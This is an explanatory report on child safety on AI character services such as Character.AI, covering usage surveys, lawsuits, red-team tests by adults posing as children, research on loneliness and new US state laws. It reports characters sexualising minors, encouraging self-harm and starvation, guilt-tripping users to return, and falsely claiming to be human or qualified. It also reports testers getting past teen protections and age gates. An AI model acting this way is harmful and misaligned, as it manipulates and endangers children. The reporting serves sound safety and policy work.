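# Keeping children safe on AI character platforms: age checks, moderation and design

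## What AI characters are and how children use them

An AI character is a chatbot that answers a user's messages as a persona, such as a fictional hero, a celebrity, a friend or a partner. The conversation can go on for as long as the user likes. Millions of teenagers have talked to such characters on Character.AI, Instagram, Messenger and similar services.

The operator of a character service is the company that offers it to the public, and keeping children safe there is mostly the operator's job. The operator has to decide whether minors (people under 18, unless a law or study sets another age) may chat at all, find out which users are minors, and control what the characters say to them. How hard it is to control what a character says depends on how the character produces its lines.

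### How a character works

Behind every character is a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. One model can play millions of characters. What tells them apart is the character card, the text that gives a character its name, history, personality and manner of speaking. Writing one takes no programming. An invented example:

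> Bram is a retired ship's cook, aged 71, who runs a café on the harbour. He is gruff but kind. He speaks in short sentences, uses no long words and calls everyone "shipmate". His opening line is "Kettle's on. Sit."

Suppose a girl who has chatted with Bram before writes that she failed a maths test today. The service puts together one text for the model. The operator's instructions, such as a rule against sexual content, usually come first. Next come the card and anything the service has stored from earlier conversations, such as her name, Ines, and the fact that her older brother does well at school. The current conversation follows, ending with her message. The model uses all of this text to generate a plausible next line for Bram, a word or part of a word at a time: "Sit down, shipmate. I burnt forty breakfasts before I got one right." The service shows Ines that line, adds it to the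 conversation, and repeats the process when she answers. Many operators also run a guard model, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe so that the service can block the unsafe ones.

No part of Bram runs between messages. The model recreates him each time from the text of the conversation, and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. In a long conversation the oldest messages drop out, so services keep a memory of short notes or summaries, which they add to the text with each new message. If Ines asks about Bram's old ship, the model will make one up, and it may make up a different one next week unless the ship's name is saved in the notes.

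Ines's own messages are also part of the text the model continues. If the conversation turns romantic or dark, that text can outweigh the card, so even an unobjectionable card can lead to a conversation its author never intended. The risk is greatest in open-ended chat, the kind of free back-and-forth Ines has with Bram. In a guided story, the user picks from a few fixed choices, so the operator can check the branches beforehand.

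Several laws use the term "companion chatbot" for an AI system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Researchers use "AI companion" to mean much the same thing. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes digital characters "created to form emotional attachments and simulate relationships with users". AI companions and AI characters overlap but are not the same. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night is using it as a companion, even though it has little or no persona. A shopkeeper in a video game has a persona but does not serve as a companion.

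### Who writes the characters, and for whom

Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz are open catalogues, where users write character cards and publish them for everyone else. Many of the characters come from films, games or real life. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a study for Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, reports that Character.AI accepted users from the age of 13 and marketed itself to them. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

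Replika is a single-companion app. The operator supplies the companion's basic personality, the user chooses its name and look, and no other user talks to it. Replika's terms allow only adults, but age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age) was weak across such services in 2025. Robb and Mann found that platforms with an adults-only rule relied on users to state their own age, and testers for Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) got past the age gates easily.

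Teenagers can find AI characters on the social networks they already use. Snapchat, which admits users from age 13, offers My AI, a single character written by the company. Meta's AI Studio lets people make their own characters for Instagram and Messenger, so it is closer to an open catalogue. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its characters while it built a new version.

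Characters in games and toys generally come from the studio or manufacturer. Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite* in 2025, and toy makers sell plush animals that use a language model to talk. These products are intended partly for minors, and some of the toys are for children too young to type.

Teenagers also use general assistants as companions, although these are not character services. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, and Anthropic sets a minimum of 18 for Claude (Axios, *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, 2025).

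### Character.AI from launch to auction

Much of what is known about children and AI characters comes from Character.AI. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two engineers who had worked on Google's chatbot LaMDA, founded the company in November 2021. They released a public test version in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. By March 2023 investors valued the company at around $1 billion. In August 2024 Google hired Shazeer, then Character.AI's chief executive, and licensed the company's technology on a non-exclusive basis.

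Families of teenage users then sued, and the company later ended open-ended chat for minors. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a business keep running under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In the filing, the company blamed high costs, along with possible liabilities from litigation and the demands of regulators.

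Character.AI named the auction's two winners on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, then less than three weeks old, won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.AI had tried to keep Smirks and Pangs' backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of the opening bid, and the company then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, put that opening bid at $10 million. Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the service running, and the deal excludes the accounts of under-18s. The court still has to approve both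 sales, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December.

### How many children use them

Estimates of how many American teenagers use AI characters run from 9% to 72%, mostly because the surveys asked about different things. Robb and Mann's 72% is for AI companions in a broad sense, while the 9% in the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) is for Character.AI alone. Two newer surveys start at age nine: Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and, from the same organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a survey of schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study that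 went beyond the United States.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17, April–May 2025 | "AI companions", including ChatGPT or Claude in that role | 72% at least once; 52% a few times a month or more |
| Faverio and Sidoti | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17, September–October 2025 | Any AI chatbot, then six products by name | 64% any chatbot; 9% Character.AI |
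| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children, 9–17, March 2026 | Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini; no character service among the examples | 67% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 US children, 9–17, published October 2026 | AI chatbots or companions, in free time | 65% |
| JED Foundation, via NPR | 5,500 US pupils, 9–17, published October 2026 | Any AI chatbot | 90%; nearly two-thirds both for schoolwork and for company or when distressed |
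| Gallup, via Gault | Over 16,000 people, 15–22, in 16 countries, published November 2026 | Purposes of AI use, companionship among them | 33% as a companion |

Robb and Mann gave their respondents a definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with". It named Character.AI and Replika as examples, but also covered ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them as companions. Chatting about one's day or getting a different perspective on a problem counted, so a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT what to say to an angry friend could honestly have answered yes. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some respondents may have confused companions with the language models behind them, though the true number was probably still large.

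The Pew survey gives a stronger reason to think the 72% figure is too high. About five months later, only 64% of teenagers of the same ages told Pew they used any AI chatbot, a category that includes companions. Pew's margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Wording may explain some of it, since a teenager who tried a chatbot once might not say they "ever use" one.

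A later question in Robb and Mann's survey is closer to what most people mean by a companion. It found that 33% of all teenagers used one for social interaction or relationships, including conversation practice (18%), emotional or mental health support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same Pew survey, also reported 12% for emotional support. Because two surveys with different samples and questionnaires produced that figure, it is more reliable than the 72%.

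The order of magnitude of the 9% figure for Character.AI looks right when compared with the company's account data. The United States has about 21 million people aged 13 to 17, and 9% of them is about 1.9 million. Harrison Dupré reports that, according to state attorneys general, the company's data show 2.1 million accounts held by American minors, out of more than 21 million American accounts. The match is partly luck, because one child can hold several accounts and another can pose as an adult. Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households earning under $75,000 a year used Character.AI, compared with 7% in richer households. Use was 10% among 15- to 17-year-olds and 7% among those aged 13 and 14. These figures date from just before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. The 2026 figures do not separate character services from ChatGPT and its rivals, so they do not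 show where those teenagers went.

Many children use AI chatbots before they turn 13, the official minimum age on the most popular ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds do. Its figure for ages 9 to 12 is just under half, compared with 58% in Common Sense Media's March survey. School use may explain the difference, because the Institute's later survey asked about free time, while 47% of the AI users aged 9 to 12 in the March survey had used AI on a school device. Neither figure measures how many children under 13 talk to AI characters.

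### Why they use them, and how often

The companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, who could choose up to three reasons, most often said they used companions for entertainment (30%) or out of curiosity about the technology (28%). The next most common reasons were getting advice (18%), having someone to talk to at any hour (17%) and not being judged (14%). Boys chose entertainment more often than girls (37% to 24%). In the Pew survey, 47% of all teenagers had used chatbots for fun and 16% had used them for casual conversation.

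More personal uses look more common in the 2026 surveys, though the questions again differ. In March, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI. Only 13% did so every week, and 5% of all children surveyed would take such a problem to a chatbot before a person. The JED Foundation's figure is much higher, but it combines companionship with any use of a chatbot when stressed or anxious. That would include the 15-year-old in Texas who told NPR he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades.

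Surveys reveal little about what happens in conversations. Yu and colleagues collected 253 chat logs, some of which took 40 minutes to read, from 11 Character.AI users aged 13 to 21. They chose eight excerpts to show to parents and experts, and sorted the interactions into three types: romantic and intimate exploration, the search for emotional support and company, and storytelling for entertainment. The study cannot show how common each type is because it had so few users, all of them volunteers.

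In Robb and Mann's survey, 13% of all the teenagers used a companion daily and another 21% a few times a week. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that children who had used a chatbot the day before had spent about an hour on it. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users enjoyed AI "a lot". Those answers are mostly about general assistants, however, and may not hold for characters. Gallup asked about companions specifically, and in most countries young people were more likely to give theirs a medium rating than a high or low one. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

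Two-thirds of the teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey found conversations with an AI companion less satisfying than those with friends. Among users of AI companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, while 6%, or roughly one in 25 of all the teenagers surveyed, spent more time with the AI. Yet a third of users had at some point discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

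## Harms reported and what the evidence shows

Most of what the public knows about harm to children from AI characters comes from lawsuits and from tests by adults posing as children. Both show what characters have written to young users. It is harder to establish whether talking to characters leaves children worse off, and most of the trials and studies that follow people over time have involved adults.

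### The kinds of harm

Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, sorted the risks of generative AI to children into six groups: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships. Kong drew the list from five guides by psychologists and child-safety organisations, then compared it with 90 relevant reports in two public databases of AI incidents. The reports added little to the list because people mostly report extreme cases. The list ranges from homework to faked images, but parents, regulators and researchers report a narrower set of harms on character services.

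Reported harms include sexual or romantic talk with minors. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes a 2025 test by ParentsTogether Action in which adults posed as children on Character.AI. In one chat, a character playing a 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a user who had said she was 12.

Kentucky's attorney general, who is suing Character.AI, alleges that its characters have also encouraged self-harm and disordered eating. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes a chat from the lawsuit in which a character both insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starving to lose weight.

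In the ParentsTogether test, a character imitating the American football player Patrick Mahomes offered a 15-year-old a marijuana edible, and another character said it would use a weapon if a 13-year-old's parents tried to take her home. The edible and the weapon were imaginary, but the worry is that a child hears an admired figure treat drugs and violence as normal.

Emotional dependence means relying on a character for comfort or company in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other relationships or activities. When the ParentsTogether testers took breaks, many characters sent messages prompting them to come back. All the testers, who were adults doing this as a job, felt some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) studied teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots through their own accounts,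 quoting from 2,254 posts on Reddit's main Character.AI forum and 545 on its ChatGPT forum. People choose whether to post there, so the counts don't show how common overreliance is.

Some characters falsely claim to be human or professionally qualified. A dermatologist character in the ParentsTogether test gave a 13-year-old medical advice and then told her it was a real person.

Unlike the other harms, loss of privacy can follow a conversation that went well. Character.AI holds private chats about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, some of them written by children. When the company went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect that material in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

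### The lawsuits

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is one side's account. It may quote real conversations, but the plaintiff's lawyers choose which ones, and the defendant has not yet answered.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, mainly one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports Garcia's allegations that Character.AI lacked the safeguards to stop her son forming an inappropriate relationship with a character, that the relationship made him withdraw from his family, and that the service did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. According to court documents, he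 was exchanging messages with the character moments before his death, and it urged him to "come home". He had also been struggling with his mental health, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so it is hard to isolate the part the character played.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who lived in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her family says she confided suicidal thoughts to a character based on Hero, from the video game *Omori*. Other characters, some from children's stories, had sexually explicit conversations with her and often started them.

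Two families in Texas sued Character.AI in December 2024. One said their 17-year-old son began to self-harm after a character brought up self-harm unprompted and spoke well of it. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) summarises another of their claims as the chatbot suggesting that murdering his parents was a reasonable way to retaliate for limits on his screen time. The other family said the service had exposed their daughter, then 11, to sexualised content for two years. If so, she started using it at about nine, below the minimum age of 13.

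On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, in Colorado, New York and Texas. The cases included the suicides of two teenagers, according to *Google, Character.AI To Settle Suicide, Violent Content Suits* (Kang, 2026). The families had claimed negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product defects. Nolan reports that the parties did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case.

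In a settlement, plaintiffs give up their claims in return for something, usually money, and the dispute ends without a judge or jury deciding who was right. So no court has ruled on whether a character caused either death. Companies may settle because they expect to lose, or because they want to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial. The size of a payment can help show which reason applied, but this amount is secret. The families' law firm and Character.AI later issued a joint statement saying the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. The statement is weak evidence that the steps work, because it came from two sides that had just settled.

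Deaths among users cannot by themselves show that a service is dangerous. American minors held about two million accounts on Character.AI, and in any group of teenagers that large, some will die by suicide whether or not they talk to characters. The lawsuits offer more evidence than the deaths alone, because they describe specific replies to users in distress. If the descriptions are accurate, some of those replies would be indefensible whatever effect they had. But nobody can know how the same child would have fared without the character.

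Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January, the day after the settlement filings. It was the first state case over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The state is suing under its own laws, including consumer protection laws, so its case concerns how the company designed and marketed the service, whereas Garcia's concerned what happened to one boy. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that characters exposed minors to sexual conversations, encouraged self-harm, trivialised drug use and gave mental health advice while calling themselves psychologists or therapists.

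Kentucky's complaint cites a Common Sense Media test of Character.AI for its opening allegations about sexual talk, drugs and self-harm, so those allegations should not count as separate confirmation of the test. The unredacted version, which the state filed in October 2026, adds chats from 2025, including the one about starvation. Horwitz reports that it is unclear how those chats came about and that the filing does not give every user's age, although it alleges that at least some were children. The chats are much stronger evidence if they came from children than if investigators produced them as tests. An email sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025 does appear to come from an ordinary user, who complained that a character had turned aggressive and told the user to jump off a bridge. Character.AI has said that it prioritises its users' safety, and Google has said that it had no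 part in developing the company's products. No court has ruled on Kentucky's allegations.

Families have since sued the makers of general assistants. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, say that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach"; OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death. In November 2026, Google faced a lawsuit alleging that its Gemini chatbot had helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide (Common Dreams, *'Should Terrify All of Us'*, 2026). If these claims are true, chatbots can do this kind of harm even without a persona.

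### Tests by adults posing as children

ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group for parents, and Heat Initiative, another campaign group, tested 50 AI characters. In about 50 hours of conversation, the researchers recorded 669 harmful replies, or roughly one every five minutes. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's media, helped them sort the replies into five categories.

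| Category | Harmful replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | Adult characters told children to hide a relationship from their parents |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 | A character suggested robbing people at knifepoint |
| Mental health risks | 58 | A character helped a 13-year-old hide that she had stopped taking antidepressants |
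| Racism and hate speech | 44 | Characters responded sympathetically to racist or misogynist ideas |

The researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. Emma, 13, had autism and depression and often felt lonely. Amir, 14, had just moved to a new state and wanted a girlfriend. For each child, they picked ten characters that might appeal to that child and had at least 5,000 previous interactions. A researcher talked to each character for 15 minutes and made the child's age clear within the first five. The team then dropped the 24 characters that gave dull or repetitive answers and held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the other 26.

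The test has several strengths. Before each character replied, both the account and the chat had indicated that the user was a child. The characters were popular enough that real children had probably encountered them. ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so anyone can check how it classified the replies. Character.AI had already announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024 and March 2025, and the test found hundreds of clear failures of those protections, though one would be enough to disprove a claim that a filter always works.

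The test does not show that a child on Character.AI would have met a harmful reply every five minutes. The first round of short chats took about 12 and a half hours, which left roughly three-quarters of the testing time for the 26 livelier characters. Testers sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves, and steering a chat towards romance tends to produce romantic replies. The test also counted single replies, so one long romantic scene could add dozens to the total, while a child who uses a character for jokes about homework might see none in a year. Measuring how often real children meet harmful replies would require a random sample of conversations from minors' accounts, which only the operator holds. The test also took place before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors.

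Common Sense Media had reached a similar conclusion in April 2025. It assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion services with Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school, and rated AI companions as a class "Unacceptable" for anyone under 18. Its testers easily got the companions to produce sexual role-play and dangerous advice. The companions also routinely claimed to be real or conscious, despite disclaimers. The testers bypassed Character.AI's protections for teenagers.

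Two teams working separately found much the same failures, so it is unlikely that either just happened to choose a few bad characters. But both organisations campaign on the issue, and Common Sense Media was backing bills on AI companions in California and New York when it published its ratings. Its testers were also trying to get bad answers. The rating rests partly on a prediction that companions will worsen some teenagers' existing mental health conditions and create compulsive attachments. Testers can observe a harmful reply but not a condition getting worse over months, and Common Sense Media called the long-term effects on development unclear and asked for more research.

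### Do characters make young people lonelier?

Lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek out AI characters. If they are, surveys will find that users are lonelier than other teenagers even when the characters do no harm. Researchers call this selection, and there is good evidence that it happens.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short transcripts of a chatbot answering a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot used warm, personal language and promised always to be there. In the other, it was kind but reminded the pupil that AI has no feelings. More of the children preferred the warm version, and those who did had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plainer version or liked both. Reading a 175-word transcript cannot have caused these difficulties,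 so the children already had them. Earlier chatbot use may have contributed, because 58% of the children had already used a companion app.

Studies of young adults link loneliness to the use and appeal of chatbots. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* (Greenwood and Shang, 2026) surveyed 361 adults and found that lonelier people aged 18 to 24 were more likely to find chatbots easier to deal with than humans. It found no clear link among those aged 48 to 54, but the evidence for a difference between the age groups was statistically weak. In a survey of students who used companion chatbots, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

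A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the harm a chatbot causes from differences in who chooses to use it. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, people who used characters for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively. People with fewer friends and relatives around them were more likely to use characters this way. Yet heavier use of chatbots in general was associated with higher wellbeing. Using characters for companionship may do harm that using them for entertainment does not, or unhappy people may use the same product for different reasons.

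Studies that follow the same people over time help because they can account for how people felt at the start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used characters most intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to use them more for companionship later, whatever their original purpose. Continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, but the association was tiny. For someone whose initial intensity of use was one standard deviation above average (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ), wellbeing a year later was about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. Early use did not otherwise predict later wellbeing.

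Zhang and colleagues think that characters replace time with other people, since heavier users at the second survey spent less time with others in person. But they measured time in person only at the second survey, alongside the chatbot use and wellbeing they wanted to explain. The same pattern would appear if people lost friends during the year and then turned to a character. Of the original group, 63% did not return, and heavy users were among those more likely to drop out. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could see. The average participant was about 30, so the study provides little direct evidence about 14-year-olds.

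Random assignment is the best way to deal with selection bias because it puts lonely people in both groups. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the 183 participants chatted or played daily, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

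That result counts against the idea that companions quickly make the average user lonelier, but it doesn't rule out smaller, slower or rarer harms. If the two groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between them could easily miss a difference smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, and 0.4 is more than ten times the association in Zhang and colleagues' study. The trial lasted three weeks, whereas Setzer talked with his character for months. People assigned to a chatbot may also form weaker attachments than people who seek one out. A trial this small would almost certainly miss a severe harm, like those the lawsuits describe, if it befell only one user in several thousand.

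It would be unethical to assign depressed 13-year-olds to an unrestricted romantic character, but researchers can look for a comparison group after the fact. This approach is called a quasi-experiment, and *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applies it to social media posts. The method can adjust for differences that appear in the data, but not for differences the data doesn't record. For example, a teenager who downloads a companion after a break-up may write gloomier posts because of the break-up rather than the companion. Character.AI's closure of open-ended chat to minors offers a cleaner comparison, because it cut off 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds. Researchers with access to both groups could check whether their wellbeing diverged afterwards, although users who lied about their age would blur the result.

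*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on social chatbots, reports that dependence and the loss of human contact are documented harms for some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured these effects across a population. The same seems true for children. Characters have given individual children replies that no responsible adult would defend, and some teenagers describe use they cannot control. Nobody has proven that characters make teenagers in general lonelier or less happy, or that they are harmless.

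### The reported benefits

The case for benefits rests on the same kinds of evidence and has the same weaknesses.

Robb and Mann found in a survey that some teenagers use companions to rehearse social situations. Yu and colleagues showed excerpts from teenagers' chats to parents and developmental psychologists. Both groups saw some value in trying out relationships and learning about boundaries, as long as the content suited the user's age. The psychologists noted that a text character has no facial expressions or tone of voice, which are much of what a young person has to learn to read. Neither study measured whether practice with a character made it easier to talk to people. A character that never gets bored or offended may be a poor model of a classmate, though a shy teenager might find it a useful place to start.

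There is better evidence that users do creative writing with characters. Some of the logs in Yu and colleagues' collection are stories that a teenager and a character wrote together. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) studied young people on Character.AI's server on Discord, a chat platform, and describes them using characters for play, identity exploration and emotional relief. The server has more than 500,000 members, but they are enthusiasts, and anyone who found the characters dull or upsetting would probably have left. The server is therefore better evidence of what people enjoy than of how typical those people are. Posts on a fan server also cannot show whether writing with a character improves a teenager's own writing.

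Comfort is the most studied benefit, but nearly all the research is on adults. The review of social chatbots finds stronger evidence for structured mental health programmes, which take users through set exercises, than for companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports a study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, especially among the loneliest. The Character.AI surveys found the opposite for companionship. Selection could explain the Japanese result just as well as a real benefit, since people who get nothing from a companion tend to stop using it. The Replika trial weakens the case for comfort as much as the case for harm, because three weeks with a companion did not reduce loneliness more, on average, than word games did. A character may still help someone through a bad evening without changing how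 lonely they are a month later.

The wording that comforts a child also seems to create attachment. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, children rated the warm chatbot 3.62 out of 5 for emotional closeness and the plain one 2.83. The warm one also scored higher for trust. Kim and colleagues describe the two as similarly helpful, but the warm chatbot averaged 4.29 for helpfulness and the plain one 3.88, a wider gap than for trust. The children still found the plain one fairly helpful, which suggests that a chatbot can give a child useful support without claiming to care. However, the children only read a single exchange about a group project and did not take part in it.

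## What the law requires of operators

In the United States, most law written specifically for AI characters is state law. California's first statute on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Colorado, California and New York each passed a stricter law later that year, and all three start to apply in 2027.

### Which services count

California's SB 243 (*Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines a companion chatbot by its abilities, whatever the operator intends. The system must converse in ordinary language, give adaptive, human-like answers, and be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The operator of an assistant like ChatGPT would therefore be unwise to assume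 that the law doesn't cover it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the definition is also slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 companion law, because it doesn't mention remembering users or sending them unprompted messages.

The definition excludes bots that only do customer service, internal business work, research or technical support. It also excludes video game characters that stick to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader would not be exempt if a player could get him to talk about a bad day at school. Stand-alone voice assistants are excluded if they don't sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A plush toy that remembers a child's name and tells her it missed her would meet neither condition.

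### Adam's Law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the statute, which keeps SB 243's definition and exclusions and also exempts colleges and employers that offer a chatbot only for study or work. The statute defines a child as anyone under 18.

The operator must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. App operators will usually rely on an age signal, which is an age range that the device's operating system or app store sends to the app. Few operators will want to treat everyone as a child, because adults would then face the children's limit of two hours a day until the operator actually knew they were adults. Under SB 243, the special duties towards minors applied only to users the operator knew were minors, so operators had little reason to find out users'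 ages.

Under the new law, operators that exclude children must do little more than publish a description of their age checks, while those that admit children have many duties, most of which start on 1 July 2027.

Before releasing a new companion chatbot, or substantially changing an existing one, the operator must assess the risks to children. The assessment covers physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must explain how it tested for these harms and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

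Open catalogues gain new characters all the time, so a separate assessment for each one would be impractical. The statute allows one assessment for "a comparable set" of chatbots, but it is unclear whether a set could include characters as different as a ship's cook and a romantic partner.

The operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents and responds to harm, how the operator identifies children, what it does with their data and which default settings it applies.

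Those default settings will probably change teenagers' experience the most. They turn off push notifications and the memory of earlier conversations, limit a continuous session to one hour, and cap a child's total time at two hours a day across all the operator's companion chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change them. Bram, the invented ship's cook, could not bring up Ines's brother the next day unless one of her parents had turned memory on. Users aged 16 and 17 may return to old conversations, as long as the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. Parents can block access for a child under 16, and the operator must actively promote these controls to parents.

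The statute lists 14 kinds of character behaviour that the operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent, many of which families and testers have reported. The list includes encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use, expressing romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, and telling a child to hide her use of the service. It also includes claiming to have emotions, claiming a special understanding of the child, flattering her excessively, and encouraging her to rely on the character for emotional support. Because the duty is to take reasonable measures, a single bad reply is not automatically a violation.

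The operator must also have a crisis protocol for children at risk of suicide and periodically remind children that they are talking to AI. It may not sell children's personal information or use what they say about themselves in a chat to target advertising at them.

SB 1119 removes the three duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors: telling them they are talking to AI, reminding them every three hours to take a break, and taking reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against urging minors into sexual conduct. The statute sets no separate date for the removal, so it should take effect with the law itself on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July. For those six months, California would have fewer rules specific to children than it has now. SB 243's rules for all users remain, including its crisis protocol and a notice that companion chatbots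 may not suit some minors. The gap may matter little in practice, because an operator that also serves New York and Colorado must have protections running there from 1 January and would gain little by leaving California out.

The last major duty to take effect is an independent audit. An operator must have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if it launches later, and then one every two years. It also needs an audit before making any substantial change that, by its own assessment, would increase the risk to children. The attorney general and the public receive summaries. The attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

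Operators with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. Character.AI, whose platform sold at auction for just over $32 million, would almost certainly be exempt. So the audit rule will apply to the largest technology companies years before it applies to the kind of company behind most known cases.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $50 million, more than the winning bid for Character.AI's platform. Children who suffer actual harm and their parents can also sue, but only over certain duties, including the crisis protocol, the default settings and the 14 behaviours. They cannot sue just because the operator skipped its risk assessment, and a claim for emotional harm requires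 serious distress. Under SB 243, by contrast, an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation even if the actual loss was smaller.

### New York and Colorado

New York's law is much shorter than Adam's Law but much stricter about characters. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features". An operator may offer them only after an age check shows that the user is not a minor.

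The first item on the list is output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" who is human, is alive or has human emotions. Read literally, that rules out nearly every AI character for minors. Bram is a fictional human, so his line about the forty burnt breakfasts would be unlawful if Ines lived in New York and the operator knew her age. The attorney general can issue rules to carry out the law, and those might exempt obvious fiction, but the text itself does not.

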